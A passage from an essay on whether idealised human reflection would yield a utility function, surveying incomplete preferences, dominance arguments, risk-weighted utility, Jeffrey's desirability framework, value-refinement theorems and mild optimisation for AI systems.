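John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that an agent with gaps could be safe from exploitation, and that one could treat it as a committee of utility maximisers in which each member has a veto. He later changed his mind. *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) argues that such a committee would do better by every member's standard if its members agreed in advance to give up some of their vetoes. The paper's example is two friends who must agree on a pizza topping, but the argument also applies to the student.

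We can treat *u*₁ and *u*₂ as the values of two committee members. Suppose there is a 60% chance that she will have A- and be offered B, and a 40% chance that she will have B and be offered A. The first member vetoes the move from A- to B, and the second vetoes the move from B to A. She therefore keeps what she has, and her expected scores are 7.4 on *u*₁ and 6.4 on *u*₂.

Before any offer arrives, the members could sign a contract. The second member agrees to always allow the move from B to A. The first agrees to allow the move from A- to B with probability two-thirds, which they settle with a random draw when they sign. Her chance of ending up in music is still 40%, but her chance of A- falls from 60% to 20%, and she now has a 40% chance of A. Her expected scores rise to 7.8 and 6.8, so both members gain and should sign.

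Wentworth and Lorell conclude that gaps of this kind are unstable, because an agent that has them gains by committing itself to more complete preferences. They present the argument as informal and acknowledge several weaknesses. It assumes that the members agree about which offers are likely. It also assumes, oddly, that they plan ahead when they write the contract but ignore the future when they trade.

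An agent who always plans ahead doesn't need the contract. If the student knows that she can exchange A- for B and then B for A, she will see that the two trades together leave her better off on both functions, and she will make them. When the offers are uncertain, under Petersen's rule she compares plans before she knows which offer will come, and the plan of refusing everything ranks below the plan in the contract.

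But her behaviour then starts to resemble a utility maximiser's. If *u*₁ has a weight of 0.6 and *u*₂ a weight of 0.4, A scores 8, and A- and B score 7 each. Someone who maximised this weighted sum would always accept A for B and would be willing to randomise between A- and B, which is the plan in the contract. Wentworth objected to Petersen's results on these grounds, arguing that the agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as if its preferences were complete.

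Petersen answers by distinguishing the plan an agent happens to pick from the plans its preferences permit. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't mean that it preferred hay. He also considers agents who discover options they had never thought of, as people deliberating for centuries would. Their earlier choices can then force some later ones, but only up to a limit. If the options fall into groups, with every option comparable to the others in its group and to nothing outside it, the agent can always choose arbitrarily among a set of options that includes at least one from each group. The student's groups are {A, A-} and {B}, so she can always choose freely between A and B.

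Wentworth's objection is serious for someone who has to predict an agent's conduct, because the conduct may be all that matters. But the question about idealised reflection is what the process should return, so Petersen's distinction matters more here. Weights of 0.6 and 0.4 would come from just one of the many plans that the student's values allow, so it would be a mistake to report them as her values.

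Gaps have another weakness, though, because the student has no reason to keep hers, whereas Byrnes's honest person has a reason to stay honest. If she came to prefer law, she would choose law, and by her present values that is no worse than choosing music. Reflection could therefore fill her gap by accident, just because of the order in which she read two books, and she would never object.

### Taking the sugar

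In "Take the Sugar" (2010), the philosopher Caspar Hare presents a puzzle about gaps in preference. An agent can't rank two prizes. A coin toss decides which prize goes in which of two opaque boxes, and someone adds a small bonus to one box. Hare asks whether the agent should prefer the box with the bonus.

The student's careers give the same structure, with a pay cut instead of a bonus. She must choose one of two sealed envelopes:

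| Envelope | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left | A | B |
| Right | B | A- |

The left envelope gives her an even chance of A or B, and the right one an even chance of A- or B. The left seems clearly better. But suppose she considers each result of the toss separately. If the coin landed heads, she is choosing between A and B, and she has no preference. If it landed tails, she is choosing between B and A-, and again she has no preference. She knows that however the coin landed, she would not prefer what is in the left envelope, so it is unclear why she should prefer that envelope now.

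Hare concluded that she should take the sugar. Other philosophers, including Miriam Schoenfield and Ryan Doody, think she may take either envelope, because she should defer to the preferences she would have if she knew how the coin had landed. Francis and Gustafsson, in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (2025), side with Hare. They defend a principle called stochastic dominance, which requires her to prefer one gamble to another if it gives her the same chances of outcomes she likes better. They also reject two standard arguments for the rival view. One is the argument from full information that the envelopes illustrate, and the other appeals to the idea that only final outcomes ultimately matter.

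A set of utility functions gives Hare's answer, because the left envelope scores 7.5 and the right one 7 on both functions. This seems right to me as practical advice only if one considers just these scores, because the student would not have her current preference if she knew how the coin had landed, whichever way it landed.

### The dominance argument

With two people the puzzle becomes an argument against gaps as such. Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024), in *Share the Sugar*, which they revised in 2025 as *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness*, imagine lives as an artist and as a banker. The student and a brother with the same values can stand in for their two people. A fair coin decides both careers, under one of two gambles:

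| Gamble | Person | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Student | A- | B |
| First | Brother | B | A- |
| Second | Student | A | B |
| Second | Brother | A | B |

Each sibling gets an even chance of A- or B from the first gamble, and an even chance of A or B from the second. The second is better for both of them, so it seems better overall. Tarsney and colleagues call the principle behind this Personal Good. It applies when each person is equally likely to exist under both gambles. One gamble is then better than the other if it gives everyone at least as great a chance of reaching each level of life, and gives somebody a greater chance of reaching some level.

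The first gamble always produces one lawyer on lower pay and one musician, while the second produces either two lawyers or two musicians. If law and music are incomparable for each sibling, it is hard to see how two lawyers could be better or worse than one of each, and a small difference in pay should not make one outcome better. So no possible result of the second gamble is better than any possible result of the first. According to a principle called Negative Dominance, one gamble is better than another only if at least one of its possible results is better than some possible result of the other. The second gamble therefore can't be better than the first.

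If the careers are incomparable, the two principles contradict each other, so anyone who accepts both principles must deny that the careers are incomparable. The proof also needs three modest background assumptions: that gambles like these exist, that two outcomes are incomparable if they differ only in which of two incomparable lives one person has, and that incomparability can persist after a small enough improvement or worsening. Tarsney and colleagues extend the argument to comparisons between whole populations, including populations of different sizes.

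Adding the siblings' scores shows which principle a set of utility functions violates. The first gamble totals 14 on both functions, however the coin lands. The second totals 20 on *u*₁ and 10 on *u*₂ if the coin lands one way, and 10 on *u*₁ and 20 on *u*₂ if it lands the other. Each result of the second gamble is therefore higher than 14 on one function and lower on the other, so the set doesn't rank it against the result of the first. But the second gamble's expected total is 15 on both functions, so the set ranks the second gamble above the first. The set therefore violates Negative Dominance, although it satisfies Personal Good.

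The same violation occurs with one person. The student prefers neither law nor music to teaching, but she prefers a coin toss between them to teaching, because the toss scores 7.5 on both functions and teaching scores 6. Lederman's *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows more generally that Negative Dominance is incompatible with independence if preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich range of options. Lederman develops a consistent theory that keeps Negative Dominance and gives up independence, so a defender of gaps has at least two ways to respond.

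Tarsney and colleagues think it is more natural to give up Negative Dominance, especially for people who regard a gap as indeterminacy between several complete rankings. On that view, the second gamble is better according to every ranking that is consistent with the siblings' values. But if the siblings give up Negative Dominance, they can no longer follow Schoenfield and Doody's recommendation to defer to the preferences they would have after the toss.

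There is also reason to doubt that both principles hold universally, even without gaps. Tarsney and colleagues describe a gamble over an unlimited number of possible people in which each person, if she exists, has a two-thirds chance of a good life, worth 1, and a one-third chance of a bad one, worth -1. The number of people grows so quickly from one possible outcome to the next that bad lives always outnumber good ones by one, so the total is certain to be -1. In the mirror-image gamble, each person has only a one-third chance of a good life, but the total is certain to be 1. Personal Good implies that the first gamble is better, but Negative Dominance implies that it is not, if outcomes are judged by their totals. At least one of the principles must fail here, which makes it easier to justify giving one up elsewhere.

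Negative Dominance holds in every reasonable theory of complete preferences, and Lederman offers this as part of its appeal. But that is limited support for applying it to someone with gaps in their preferences, since such gaps are what is in dispute. The argument does show that accepting gaps has a drawback, because the student must then be willing to prefer a gamble to a sure thing while knowing that she will not prefer any of the gamble's results to that sure thing.

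Cian Dorr, Jacob Nebel and Jake Zuehl also argue against incomparability, using the principle that if one thing is good and another is not, the first is better. Carlson and Risberg (2025) reply to that argument in *In defense of value incomparability*, but this does not affect the conflict between Personal Good and Negative Dominance.

### Giving up independence

People who reflected well might instead keep completeness and reject independence. The best-known theory of this kind is risk-weighted expected utility theory, which the philosopher Lara Buchak defended in 2013. It describes an agent with a utility function *u*, which measures how good each outcome is, and a risk function *r*, which measures how much weight the agent gives to a chance of doing better. The risk function rises from *r*(0) = 0 to *r*(1) = 1.

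List a gamble's outcomes from worst to best as *x*₁ to *xₙ*, with probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ*. Its value is:

*u*(*x*₁) + *r*(*p*₂ + … + *pₙ*)[*u*(*x*₂) − *u*(*x*₁)] + … + *r*(*pₙ*)[*u*(*xₙ*) − *u*(*xₙ*₋₁)]

The agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since she is sure to get at least that much. She then adds each further improvement, weighted by *r*(*p*), where *p* is her chance of getting at least that improvement. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. If *r*(*p*) = *p*², she is cautious, and a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth 0 + 0.5² × 100 = 25 to her, rather than 50.

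Here 0 and 100 are utilities, so she is being cautious about utility itself, which the four axioms rule out. She gives bad outcomes more weight than an average would. Tarsney and colleagues note that the theory satisfies stochastic dominance, so she never prefers a gamble that gives her plainly worse chances.

The main objection concerns choices made in sequence. Suppose that success in music is worth 100 to the student, failure is worth 0, and law is worth a guaranteed 30. (These numbers replace the earlier ones.) Tomorrow an orchestra will toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gets a permanent seat and is sure to succeed. If it lands tails, she must choose between law and an ordinary music career, which is equally likely to succeed or fail.

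Before the toss, she compares two plans. Choosing music after tails gives her a 75% chance of success, worth 0.75² × 100 = 56.25. Choosing law after tails guarantees at least 30 and gives her an even chance of 100, worth 30 + 0.5² × 70 = 47.5. She therefore prefers the music plan. But once the coin lands tails, music is worth 25 and law 30, so she will choose law. Independence rules out this reversal, because the two plans differ only in what happens after tails.

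If she foresees her change of mind, she will accept a loss to prevent it. Suppose she can sign a contract that commits her to music but lowers her utility by 5 units. With the contract her plan is worth 51.25, more than 47.5, so she signs. But she could have followed the same plan without the contract, so signing leaves her 5 units worse off however things turn out. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) defends the expected-utility axioms with arguments of this kind. As Thornley points out, Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms assume completeness, so they don't work against someone with gaps in her preferences. Buchak's agent ranks every gamble, so she can't avoid them in this way.

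She could be resolute, making the plan and sticking to it after tails. This saves the 5 units, but she then has to choose music when she prefers law. Under Thornley's policy, the student with gaps never has to make such a sacrifice. Sequential choice is therefore a more serious problem for people who reject independence than for people who reject completeness. A reflection process could reduce the problem by returning a complete plan for its successors to follow, although they would need some reason to follow it once they no longer preferred it.

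### Impossibility theorems in ethics

Peter Eckersley, a computer scientist, thought that ethics itself gives a reason to abandon complete orderings. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists him among the critics of the view that human preferences fit a utility function. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from results about populations by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. The simplest uses four conditions, each of which sounds reasonable. Suppose that a welfare level of 100 is very high and anything below 5 is very low:

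- Start with ten people at 100. Raise them to 101 and add a huge number of people at 1. Everyone already there gains and the new lives are worth living, so the result is not worse.
- Now put everyone at 2 instead. If the added group is large enough, this equal population is at least as good as the unequal one.
- Put everyone at 3. This is better, since everybody gains.
- But some small population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low welfare, however large. If the original ten are such a population, they are at least as good as the huge population at 3.

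If every pair of populations has a ranking, "not worse" means "at least as good". The huge population at 3 must then be better than the original ten, while the original ten must be at least as good as the huge population, which makes the ranking circular. So no complete and transitive ordering satisfies all four conditions. Eckersley adds that learning values from people's judgments does not avoid the problem if the output must still be a complete ordering. Idealised reflection faces the same problem if its output must be a complete ordering.

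He proposes to leave some of the comparisons unranked, and proves that at least two links in the circle must be unranked. If only one were, the ranking of that pair would follow from the other links by transitivity.

His other proposal is to give each comparison a probability. In any complete ordering, at least one link in the circle must fail, so the probabilities of failure add up to at least 1. With four links, at least one therefore has a probability of failure of at least 1/4. With *n* + 1 links, the bound is 1/(*n* + 1).

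A complete ordering would have to reverse one of the four judgments outright, but a partial ordering can avoid this by leaving the original ten unranked against both the unequal population and the huge population at 3. The first condition still holds, because an unranked population is not worse, and so do the second and third. Only the fourth fails, and it fails mildly, because the ordering no longer ranks the ten at least level with the huge population but doesn't rank them below it either.

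The dominance argument, however, applies to this escape. Tarsney and colleagues apply it to theories on which adding a person with a slightly good life makes a population incomparable with the original. These theories avoid some of the conclusions Arrhenius found troubling, but they have to give up either Personal Good or Negative Dominance. A partial ordering thus avoids one conflict between plausible principles by accepting another, and which is worse is a matter of judgment.

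The probabilistic version gives less support to a weaker ordering. Eckersley says it fits the view that one complete ordering is correct and we don't know which. If that view is right, the probabilities describe the uncertainty of people who haven't finished thinking, and better reflection might still end in a utility function.

Much of his case also depends on present circumstances. He says it would be irresponsible to build any of the troubling conclusions into a powerful system while people are so uncertain and divided about them. He also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to disempower others. These are good reasons for caution in a machine that has to act now, but people with centuries to deliberate might come to accept one of the conclusions. Some philosophers already accept that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be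 better than a small, very happy one.

Eckersley thinks the largest difficulty for partial orderings is deciding what to do when the ordering doesn't rank the options. An agent could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, or do research to break the tie, but he considers none of these ideal. For the student, research may be the most attractive, since she has imagined her two careers only in outline.

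## The case for valuations that are still being refined

If the student researches her two careers, she will learn facts, such as what orchestras pay, and notice distinctions she had never drawn. A career in music could mean playing in an orchestra, teaching children or writing film scores, and she may like some of these much more than others. Before she notices these distinctions, she can have an opinion of a career in music as a whole without having any opinion of its varieties. Each variety divides further once she thinks about it.

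A standard utility function is a poor fit for valuations that are still being refined, because decision theorists usually take an outcome to be a complete description of everything the agent could care about. Someone still discovering what she could care about has no complete descriptions to score. Perhaps reflection only ever gives her values for the things she can currently think about, and she keeps revising these without arriving at a utility function over complete descriptions.

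### Demski's target

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski (2020) defends this view while staying close to standard decision theory. The essay began as a thought about Armstrong's plan to build a utility function from a person's mental models. Demski argues against a position he calls reductive utility, which consists of three claims: a rational agent's beliefs are about worlds, meaning possible physical configurations of the whole universe; her preferences are a function that gives each world a real number; and a computer program could calculate that number to any desired accuracy.

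Suppose a woman cares about beauty and the universe consists of quarks. Under the first two tenets, her utility function has to contain a beauty detector that works on arrangements of quarks, since the arrangement is its only input. If she later learned that quarks consist of something smaller, she would need a new function. The tenets also leave her nothing to be uncertain about once she knows all the physical facts, so any moral facts must follow from the physical ones.

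Demski would start from the agent's own point of view. The agent knows about parents and oranges long before she hears of quarks, and she infers all of them from experience. Her beliefs and values can therefore be about anything she can think of, at whatever level of detail she thinks of it.

### Jeffrey's desirability

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey worked out the mathematics for such an agent in the 1960s, with help from the mathematician Ethan Bolker. In their framework both probability and value attach to propositions, such as "I live near my parents". Jeffrey called a proposition's value its desirability. One rule connects the desirability of a proposition to that of its parts. Suppose *A* can come true in two incompatible ways, *B*₁ and *B*₂, and *q* is the probability of *B*₁ given *A*. Then:

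*U*(*A*) = *q* × *U*(*A* and *B*₁) + (1 − *q*) × *U*(*A* and *B*₂)

The woman with the job offer gives "I live near my parents" a desirability of 6. On reflection, she sees that she might visit them happily every week, which is worth 7, or that they might argue, which is worth 3. If she thinks the happy version has a probability of 0.75, the rule holds, because 0.75 × 7 + 0.25 × 3 = 6. She can then divide the happy version according to whether her father stays well. If his staying well is worth 8 with probability 0.8, and his falling ill is worth 3 with probability 0.2, the average is 7, as the rule requires.

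The usual theory starts at the bottom level, with the utility of each complete world, and calculates everything above it. Jeffrey's rule only requires the numbers at different levels to agree, so an agent may start at any level, and there need not be a bottom one. Bolker's theorem assumes there is no bottom level, because it requires that every proposition can be divided further.

Desirabilities also depend on beliefs. If the woman comes to think that happy visits and arguments are equally likely, the desirability of living near her parents falls to 5, even though she likes visits and arguments as much as before. The framework does not separately represent values that stay fixed while beliefs change.

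Jeffrey's theory gives up only the finished function on worlds. Bolker's theorem still assumes completeness, meaning that the agent can rank any two propositions in her framework, so it doesn't apply to a student who can't rank law against music.

Demski finds it hard to believe that people have a utility function, even approximately, but easier to believe that they have expectations about propositions. Readers of his essay disagreed about whether their own thinking feels that way. One said that he judges an action by asking how likely its consequences are and how good each would be, and that Jeffrey seemed to want him to pretend he did neither. Another, while choosing between a video game, some work and the piano, could not separate his beliefs from his values. When an activity became less attractive, he seemed to have learned something about what would happen if he chose it. Two people's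 introspection is weak evidence, and Jeffrey's rule allows the first reader's calculation without requiring that he be able to continue it down to complete worlds.

### A button that can wait until tomorrow

The third tenet, computability, rules out some preferences that are easy to describe. In Demski's example, pressing a button is worth 10 to an agent, whichever day she does it, and never pressing it is worth −10. On any given day she can wait until tomorrow without losing anything, but if she always waits, she gets −10.

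We can write each possible history as an endless string of digits, with 0 for a day without a press and 1 for the day of the press. No program can calculate the utility of every such string. Suppose a program returned −10 for the string of all zeros. It would have to do so after reading finitely many digits, say a thousand. But a history in which she presses the button on day 1,001 begins with the same thousand zeros, so the program would return −10 for that history too, although its utility is 10.

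Jeffrey's agent needs only a probability that she will ever press the button, which she can update every day, rather than an evaluation of the whole string. Suppose she starts with a probability of 1/2 that she never will, 1/4 that she will on day one, 1/8 on day two, and so on. Her probability of ever pressing is 1/2, so her situation is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. After one day without a press, the probability falls to 1/3 and the value to about −3.3. After two days, they are 1/5 and −6. Pressing the button today is worth 10, so she presses it at once.

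People do have preferences of this kind. Someone who wants humanity to survive forever cares about a fact that no finite stretch of history can confirm.

Keeping all one's desirabilities consistent, as Jeffrey's framework requires, can take an enormous amount of calculation. Demski would therefore also ground his view in logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical claims nobody has yet proved or refuted, and revises them as more computation becomes available. The probabilities may be inconsistent at any given time, as long as no efficient betting strategy could make unlimited profit from them while risking only a limited amount.

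On this version the agent has no utility function to consult. Utility is uncertain, and she has only her current expectation of it. Disturbingly, if waiting has some benefit, she could put off pressing the button forever while always believing that she would eventually press it, and her beliefs would still count as coherent. Demski accepts this, noting that the agent's reasoning about her own future is fallible and that logical induction does not guarantee correct beliefs about questions no program can settle. He adds that people might well object to a machine that behaved this way.

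He later wrote that he had combined three separate points for illustration: beliefs can be about events instead of worlds, so can utilities, and uncomputable utilities look less strange once one accepts this. He said most of it was Jeffrey's insight from decades earlier.

### Kosoy's reply

In a critical review of *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy agrees that a utility function on physical configurations is a bad idea, since an agent would have to replace the function whenever its understanding of physics improved. But she thinks Jeffrey's framework only hints at a solution. She says a full solution would specify the language in which the agent forms propositions and how observations change their desirability, and would then prove that an agent who works this way does well.

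Kosoy also doesn't think one has to give up utility functions to solve the problem. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, by Kosoy and Appel, describes an agent whose hypotheses cover both physical states and computations. Each hypothesis may describe the physical states in its own terms, and a mathematical operation then determines which computations the physical universe is running. The agent can therefore have a utility function over computations, such as those that make up a person's mind, and keep it when the agent's theory of physics changes.

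This reply has its own drawbacks. The theory replaces ordinary expected value with a more cautious measure, the worst expectation across a set of probability distributions. Its utility function therefore no longer quite ranks gambles by their average utility, as it would under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Kosoy also mentions a caveat called the monotonicity principle. Roughly, it forbids the agent to prefer that the universe run fewer computations, which would be a severe restriction for anyone who wants fewer minds to be in pain. Still, the theory is a counterexample to the claim that an agent whose concepts change can't have a utility function.

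Kosoy finds the button example less convincing. Suppose someone picks a computer program at random by tossing coins, and the agent will press the button on day *n* if the program halts after *n* steps. This is easy to simulate day by day. But the probability that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program ever halts, which is Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it. Jeffrey's agent would need this number to value its situation even on the first morning, so here desirabilities are no easier to compute than the utilities of complete histories. A logical inductor would still estimate it, but Kosoy doubts that this settles the matter.

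Another problem, from the discussion under the essay, is that there may be no optimal plan. If pressing the button on day *n* is worth 10 − 1/*n* and never pressing is the worst result, pressing a day later is always slightly better. Demski would settle for a limit on how much the agent loses. He wants a theory to cover every preference that nobody can exploit, so that it doesn't exclude some that people have.

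The disagreement in that discussion that matters most for idealised reflection was about whether the work of forming concepts ever ends. Kosoy said it is fairly clear that she cares about people, so her utility function includes a model of what a person is, and anything that fits the model counts. Demski answered with two ways of seeing the world, a classical economist's and a hippie's. The economist might see a forest as property with a price, for example, and the hippie might see it as part of a living whole. Anyone who finds something right in both views has to reconcile them through philosophical work, because the views are mostly about different things and can't simply be averaged. Demski saw no reason to assume that this work ever finishes and leaves a utility function defined over a fixed list of entities.

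Kosoy doubted that a theory of rationality should cover changes in preferences at all. People are only partly coherent, and their preferences change over time. On this view, how those preferences change is a fact about people that an AI system would have to learn, not something that can be derived from a mathematical principle of rationality.

Even if that is right, it doesn't show that idealised reflection would return a finished utility function. Reconciling the economist with the hippie is the kind of work people would do in reflection, whether or not rationality requires it. If that work never ends, any function they returned would only describe their valuations at the stage they had reached.

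### The value of refining one's values

Demski describes an agent whose valuation can always become finer, but he doesn't say what she gains by refining it. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) answers this within Jeffrey's framework. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that, under certain conditions, free evidence about the world can't lower a rational agent's expected utility. Taking this theorem as their model, London and Mohseni prove a similar result for learning about one's own values.

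The agent starts with a rough list of the acts available to her. A refinement divides one of these, *A*, using a distinction she hadn't considered, which gives her two more specific acts, "*A* and *B*₁" and "*A* and *B*₂". She can then choose between them. She doesn't know in advance what distinction she will find or how much she will like each new act, but she has probabilities for the possible results.

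A rule that London and Mohseni call the refinement reflection principle governs these expectations. Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be the values she will give to the two parts and *q* the probability she will give to the first part if she does *A*. Her present value for *A* must then equal the value she expects it to have after refinement:

*U*₀(*A*) = E[*qu*₁ + (1 − *q*)*u*₂]

E is the average over the results she thinks possible. If she expects careful thought to make *A* look worse, she should lower its value now. The values may still change a lot, as long as she can't predict the direction.

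Suppose a year at the conservatory is worth 5 to the student. She expects closer inspection to divide it into two equally likely parts, perhaps performance and composition. The parts could be worth 7 and 3, or 5 each, and she thinks these two possibilities are equally likely.

| Result of refinement | Probability | Average of the parts | Better part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts worth 7 and 3 | 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
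| Parts worth 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expected value | | 5 | 6 |

The principle holds, because the average is 5 either way. But after the refinement she can choose the better part rather than accept the average. The better part is worth 6 in expectation, so thinking about the year before she commits gains her 1.

The general theorem is that refining the act she currently ranks highest has a strictly positive expected gain if the principle holds and she thinks there is some chance that the parts differ in value. This follows because the larger of two numbers is never below their average, and is above it whenever they differ.

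If every refinement takes the same effort and each promises less than the one before, she should continue until the expected gain no longer outweighs the effort. With gains of 1, 0.5, 0.25 and so on, and the effort of each refinement valued at 0.3, she should refine twice, for a net gain of 0.9. Refinement takes almost no effort in idealised reflection, so under this rule people have no reason to stop while they might still find a distinction that matters. Whether their values would approach a limit anyway is a separate question.

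### Conflicts between values

The student found it hard to choose because law was better on one of her two utility functions and music on the other. With law at (10, 5) and music at (5, 10), she could choose by deciding how much weight to give each function. London and Mohseni point out that she may not need to set those weights, because refinement could reveal an option that is better on both functions.

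Suppose she divides law into commercial work, at (9, −1), and representing musicians in disputes with their record companies, at (11, 11). If her legal career is equally likely to take either form, the two average (10, 5), as the principle requires. Representing musicians beats both commercial work and music on both functions, so she should choose it however she weights them. But law could also have divided into (12, 4) and (8, 6), which have the same average. Neither of these beats music on both functions, so her conflict would remain.

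This approach appeals to people who think some values should not have an exchange rate. London and Mohseni mention Kantian theories, on which treating a person as having a price violates her dignity, even if one could calculate it. If one option is best on every value, an agent can choose it without making that calculation. The result also applies to Levi's theory of choice, in which an agent looks for weights among fixed values, whereas refinement can change the values themselves.

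The theorem is weaker than this suggests. It shows only that refinement has a positive probability of revealing such an option if the agent's probabilities allow for a range of results in which one exists. London and Mohseni call this condition mild, since it fails only if the agent is certain that no such option exists. But a positive probability can be as low as one in a million. The theorem doesn't establish how often reflection would dissolve real conflicts, and a process that returned only a utility function would still need weights for the conflicts that remained.

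The results for two people are more substantial. An arborist and a baker find a rare orange and both want it. If they divide it in half, each gets half of what he wants. Once they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, each can have everything he wants. London and Mohseni prove a version of this for a standard model of bargaining between two people in symmetrical positions. Both bargainers expect to gain from refinement if there is some chance that they care about the parts in different proportions, and they gain most when their priorities are exactly opposed.

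They also consider games in which one player's gain is always the other's loss. When one player divides an act into two versions, both players may prefer the same version, and the other version drops out of play. This can only help them, so the expected total of their payoffs at the best equilibrium rises above zero. The result doesn't hold for chess or poker, where the rules guarantee that the players' interests stay opposed. The theorem as stated excludes only perfectly opposed changes in the players' payoffs, but the proof relies on the stronger assumption that the changes have no tendency to be opposed. The theorem also concerns only the players' total payoff, so one of them could still end up worse off.

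### What the theorems take for granted

An agent gains from dividing an option only if she can choose which part she gets. The woman can divide "I move abroad" into thriving and being miserable, and Jeffrey's rule still applies, but she gains nothing from the division because she can't simply choose to thrive. Much of what people would learn about their values in centuries of thought may likewise show them how good things are without giving them new options.

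The refinement reflection principle also limits which changes of mind the theorems cover. According to the *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, people's evaluations often change predictably over their lives. Someone may feel lucky at 20 to get a job with frequent travel, and at 40 strongly prefer to travel only occasionally. He can know this at 20 without having any reason to dislike travel then. London and Mohseni set such changes aside and consider only cases where an agent specifies more precisely what she already endorses. But ten years of good thinking would probably change the woman in both ways, and it may be very hard to tell the two kinds of change apart.

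Arguments for maximising expected utility usually assume that the agent's values are settled. Under London and Mohseni's conditions, however, an agent who maximises at once expects to do worse than one who refines her values first. They conclude that rational choice should have two stages, "refine, then maximize", and that an agent should treat her utility function as a hypothesis that further thought may revise. They think this favours theories that recognise many irreducible values over those that recognise one.

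However, their agent has a utility function at every stage, except when her values conflict. She starts with one, refines it, and maximises the result. They also define an ideal agent who has evaluated every possible refinement and has a value for every proposition. So their theory would fit into HRH with little difficulty. Each round could return a utility function on a richer set of propositions, and Gao's format would only have to let that set grow.

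Even so, a utility function would leave out the value of thinking further about each act. Suppose two acts are each worth 5 to the student, but she has examined one exhaustively and is still refining her valuation of the other, the year at the conservatory. A utility function treats them as equal, although another week of thought is worth 1 to her if it is about the conservatory and nothing if it is about the other act. A process that hands its verdict to a successor would do better to include an estimate of what further refinement would reveal.

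### Acting before reflection is finished

A refined valuation may be good enough for choosing a course of study. It is much riskier to give a provisional valuation to a powerful AI system that will pursue it as far as it can. A commenter on Gao's post about HRH argued that no such system should be a utility maximiser, because even a superintelligent one would have only predictions of what people would conclude after idealised reflection. These predictions are subject to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop tracking a goal once someone pursues the measure itself.

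Suppose a friend had to choose a life for the woman from a thousand possibilities, using rough estimates of her final verdict on each. If he picked the life with the highest estimate, that estimate would probably be much too high, because a large overestimate is one of the main ways for a life to reach the top of the list. The more lives he searched, the larger the overestimate would tend to be.

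The commenter therefore thought that utility maximisation is safe only after reflection is finished, which will probably never happen because reflection has no natural end. Until then a system should optimise mildly, stopping well short of pursuing its current best estimate regardless of what else is lost, and optimise harder only as its confidence grows. He acknowledged that nobody understands mild optimisation very well as a theory of decision. The friend might choose at random among the hundred lives with the highest estimates, for example, but it isn't clear why he should consider a hundred rather than ten.

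Gao agreed that we would want mild optimisation in practice. His own preference, which he called purely aesthetic, was for a utility maximiser that cares about a latent variable, a quantity that has to be inferred from evidence because nobody observes it directly. The variable would be whatever reflection eventually converges to, and the system would estimate it with something like logical induction.

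This would make the system cautious in some of the ways the commenter wanted. A system that treats each estimate as fallible evidence about a hidden verdict will correct it. Suppose the true verdicts on the thousand lives follow a bell curve and the errors follow another of the same width. A life that scores 10 points above average then has an expected true verdict only about 5 points above average. If the estimates for very strange lives are less reliable, those lives get a larger discount, and the friend will tend to prefer lives he understands. But the correction works only if he knows how unreliable his estimates are, and nobody has a record of predicting what people conclude after centuries of thought. If he is overconfident, he will correct too little and still favour lives he has overrated. This is a good practical reason for mild optimisation even if Gao's proposal is right in principle.

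Gao said that the main obstacles were working out how to build such a system and keeping the reflection from oscillating forever. If the reflection never settled, the hidden variable would have no value to estimate. Jeffrey's agent would not face this difficulty, because her desirabilities only have to agree with one another. But their agreement could not show her that she had come any closer to what she would finally endorse.

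## The case for a structure of reasons and norms

The woman with the job offer gave living near her parents a desirability of 6. She might value it because her parents depend on her, because she enjoys their company, or because she would feel guilty anywhere else. Any of these could produce a 6. Suppose her brother then moves back and takes over their care. If she was staying because they depended on her, she is now free to go. If she was staying for their company, nothing has changed. If she was staying mainly out of guilt, she may decide that she never had a good reason to stay.

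People who reflected well might therefore want to pass on their reasons, and treat any ranking as a consequence of those reasons. On this view, reflection returns an account of why things matter.

### Korsgaard's test

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard put this kind of questioning at the centre of ethics in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). Byrd's *Christine Korsgaard on Reflection and Reflective Endorsement* explains that Korsgaard starts from the human ability to step back from a belief or desire and ask whether to act on it. In her words, "Now the impulse doesn't dominate me and now I have a problem."

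Suppose the woman feels a strong pull towards the job, then steps back and asks whether the pull gives her a reason to go. For Korsgaard, the answer depends on her practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living. If she thinks of herself as someone who looks after her family, her parents' needs give her a reason to stay. If the pull is mostly a wish to impress her old classmates, she may find nothing in her idea of herself that supports it.

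The test ends with her endorsing an action, but she endorses it for a reason that applies beyond this one choice. Her preference for staying over leaving is only one consequence of "I stay with people who depend on me", which will also bear on what she does when a friend falls ill.

Korsgaard goes further and claims that the test "is morality itself", not just a way of justifying it. If she is right, something becomes a reason for people by surviving the test, so when they reflect, they aren't trying to discover a ranking that was correct all along.

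The test gives less help when reasons conflict. In Byrd's example, a man is hiding Jewish people in his home and a Nazi officer asks him whether anyone is there. If he identifies as someone who always tells the truth, he has a reason to answer honestly, but he has a stronger reason to lie if he identifies most as someone who protects the vulnerable. Korsgaard holds that an obligation is unconditional when breaking it would make a person lose a fundamental part of her identity. But some people would lose such a part whichever obligation they broke, so they also need to know how their reasons weigh against each other.

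### Reason structures

*What Matters and How it Matters* (Dietrich and List 2017) gives a formal account of reasons and their weights. Dietrich and List developed it to represent moral theories, but a reflection process could return the same kind of object.

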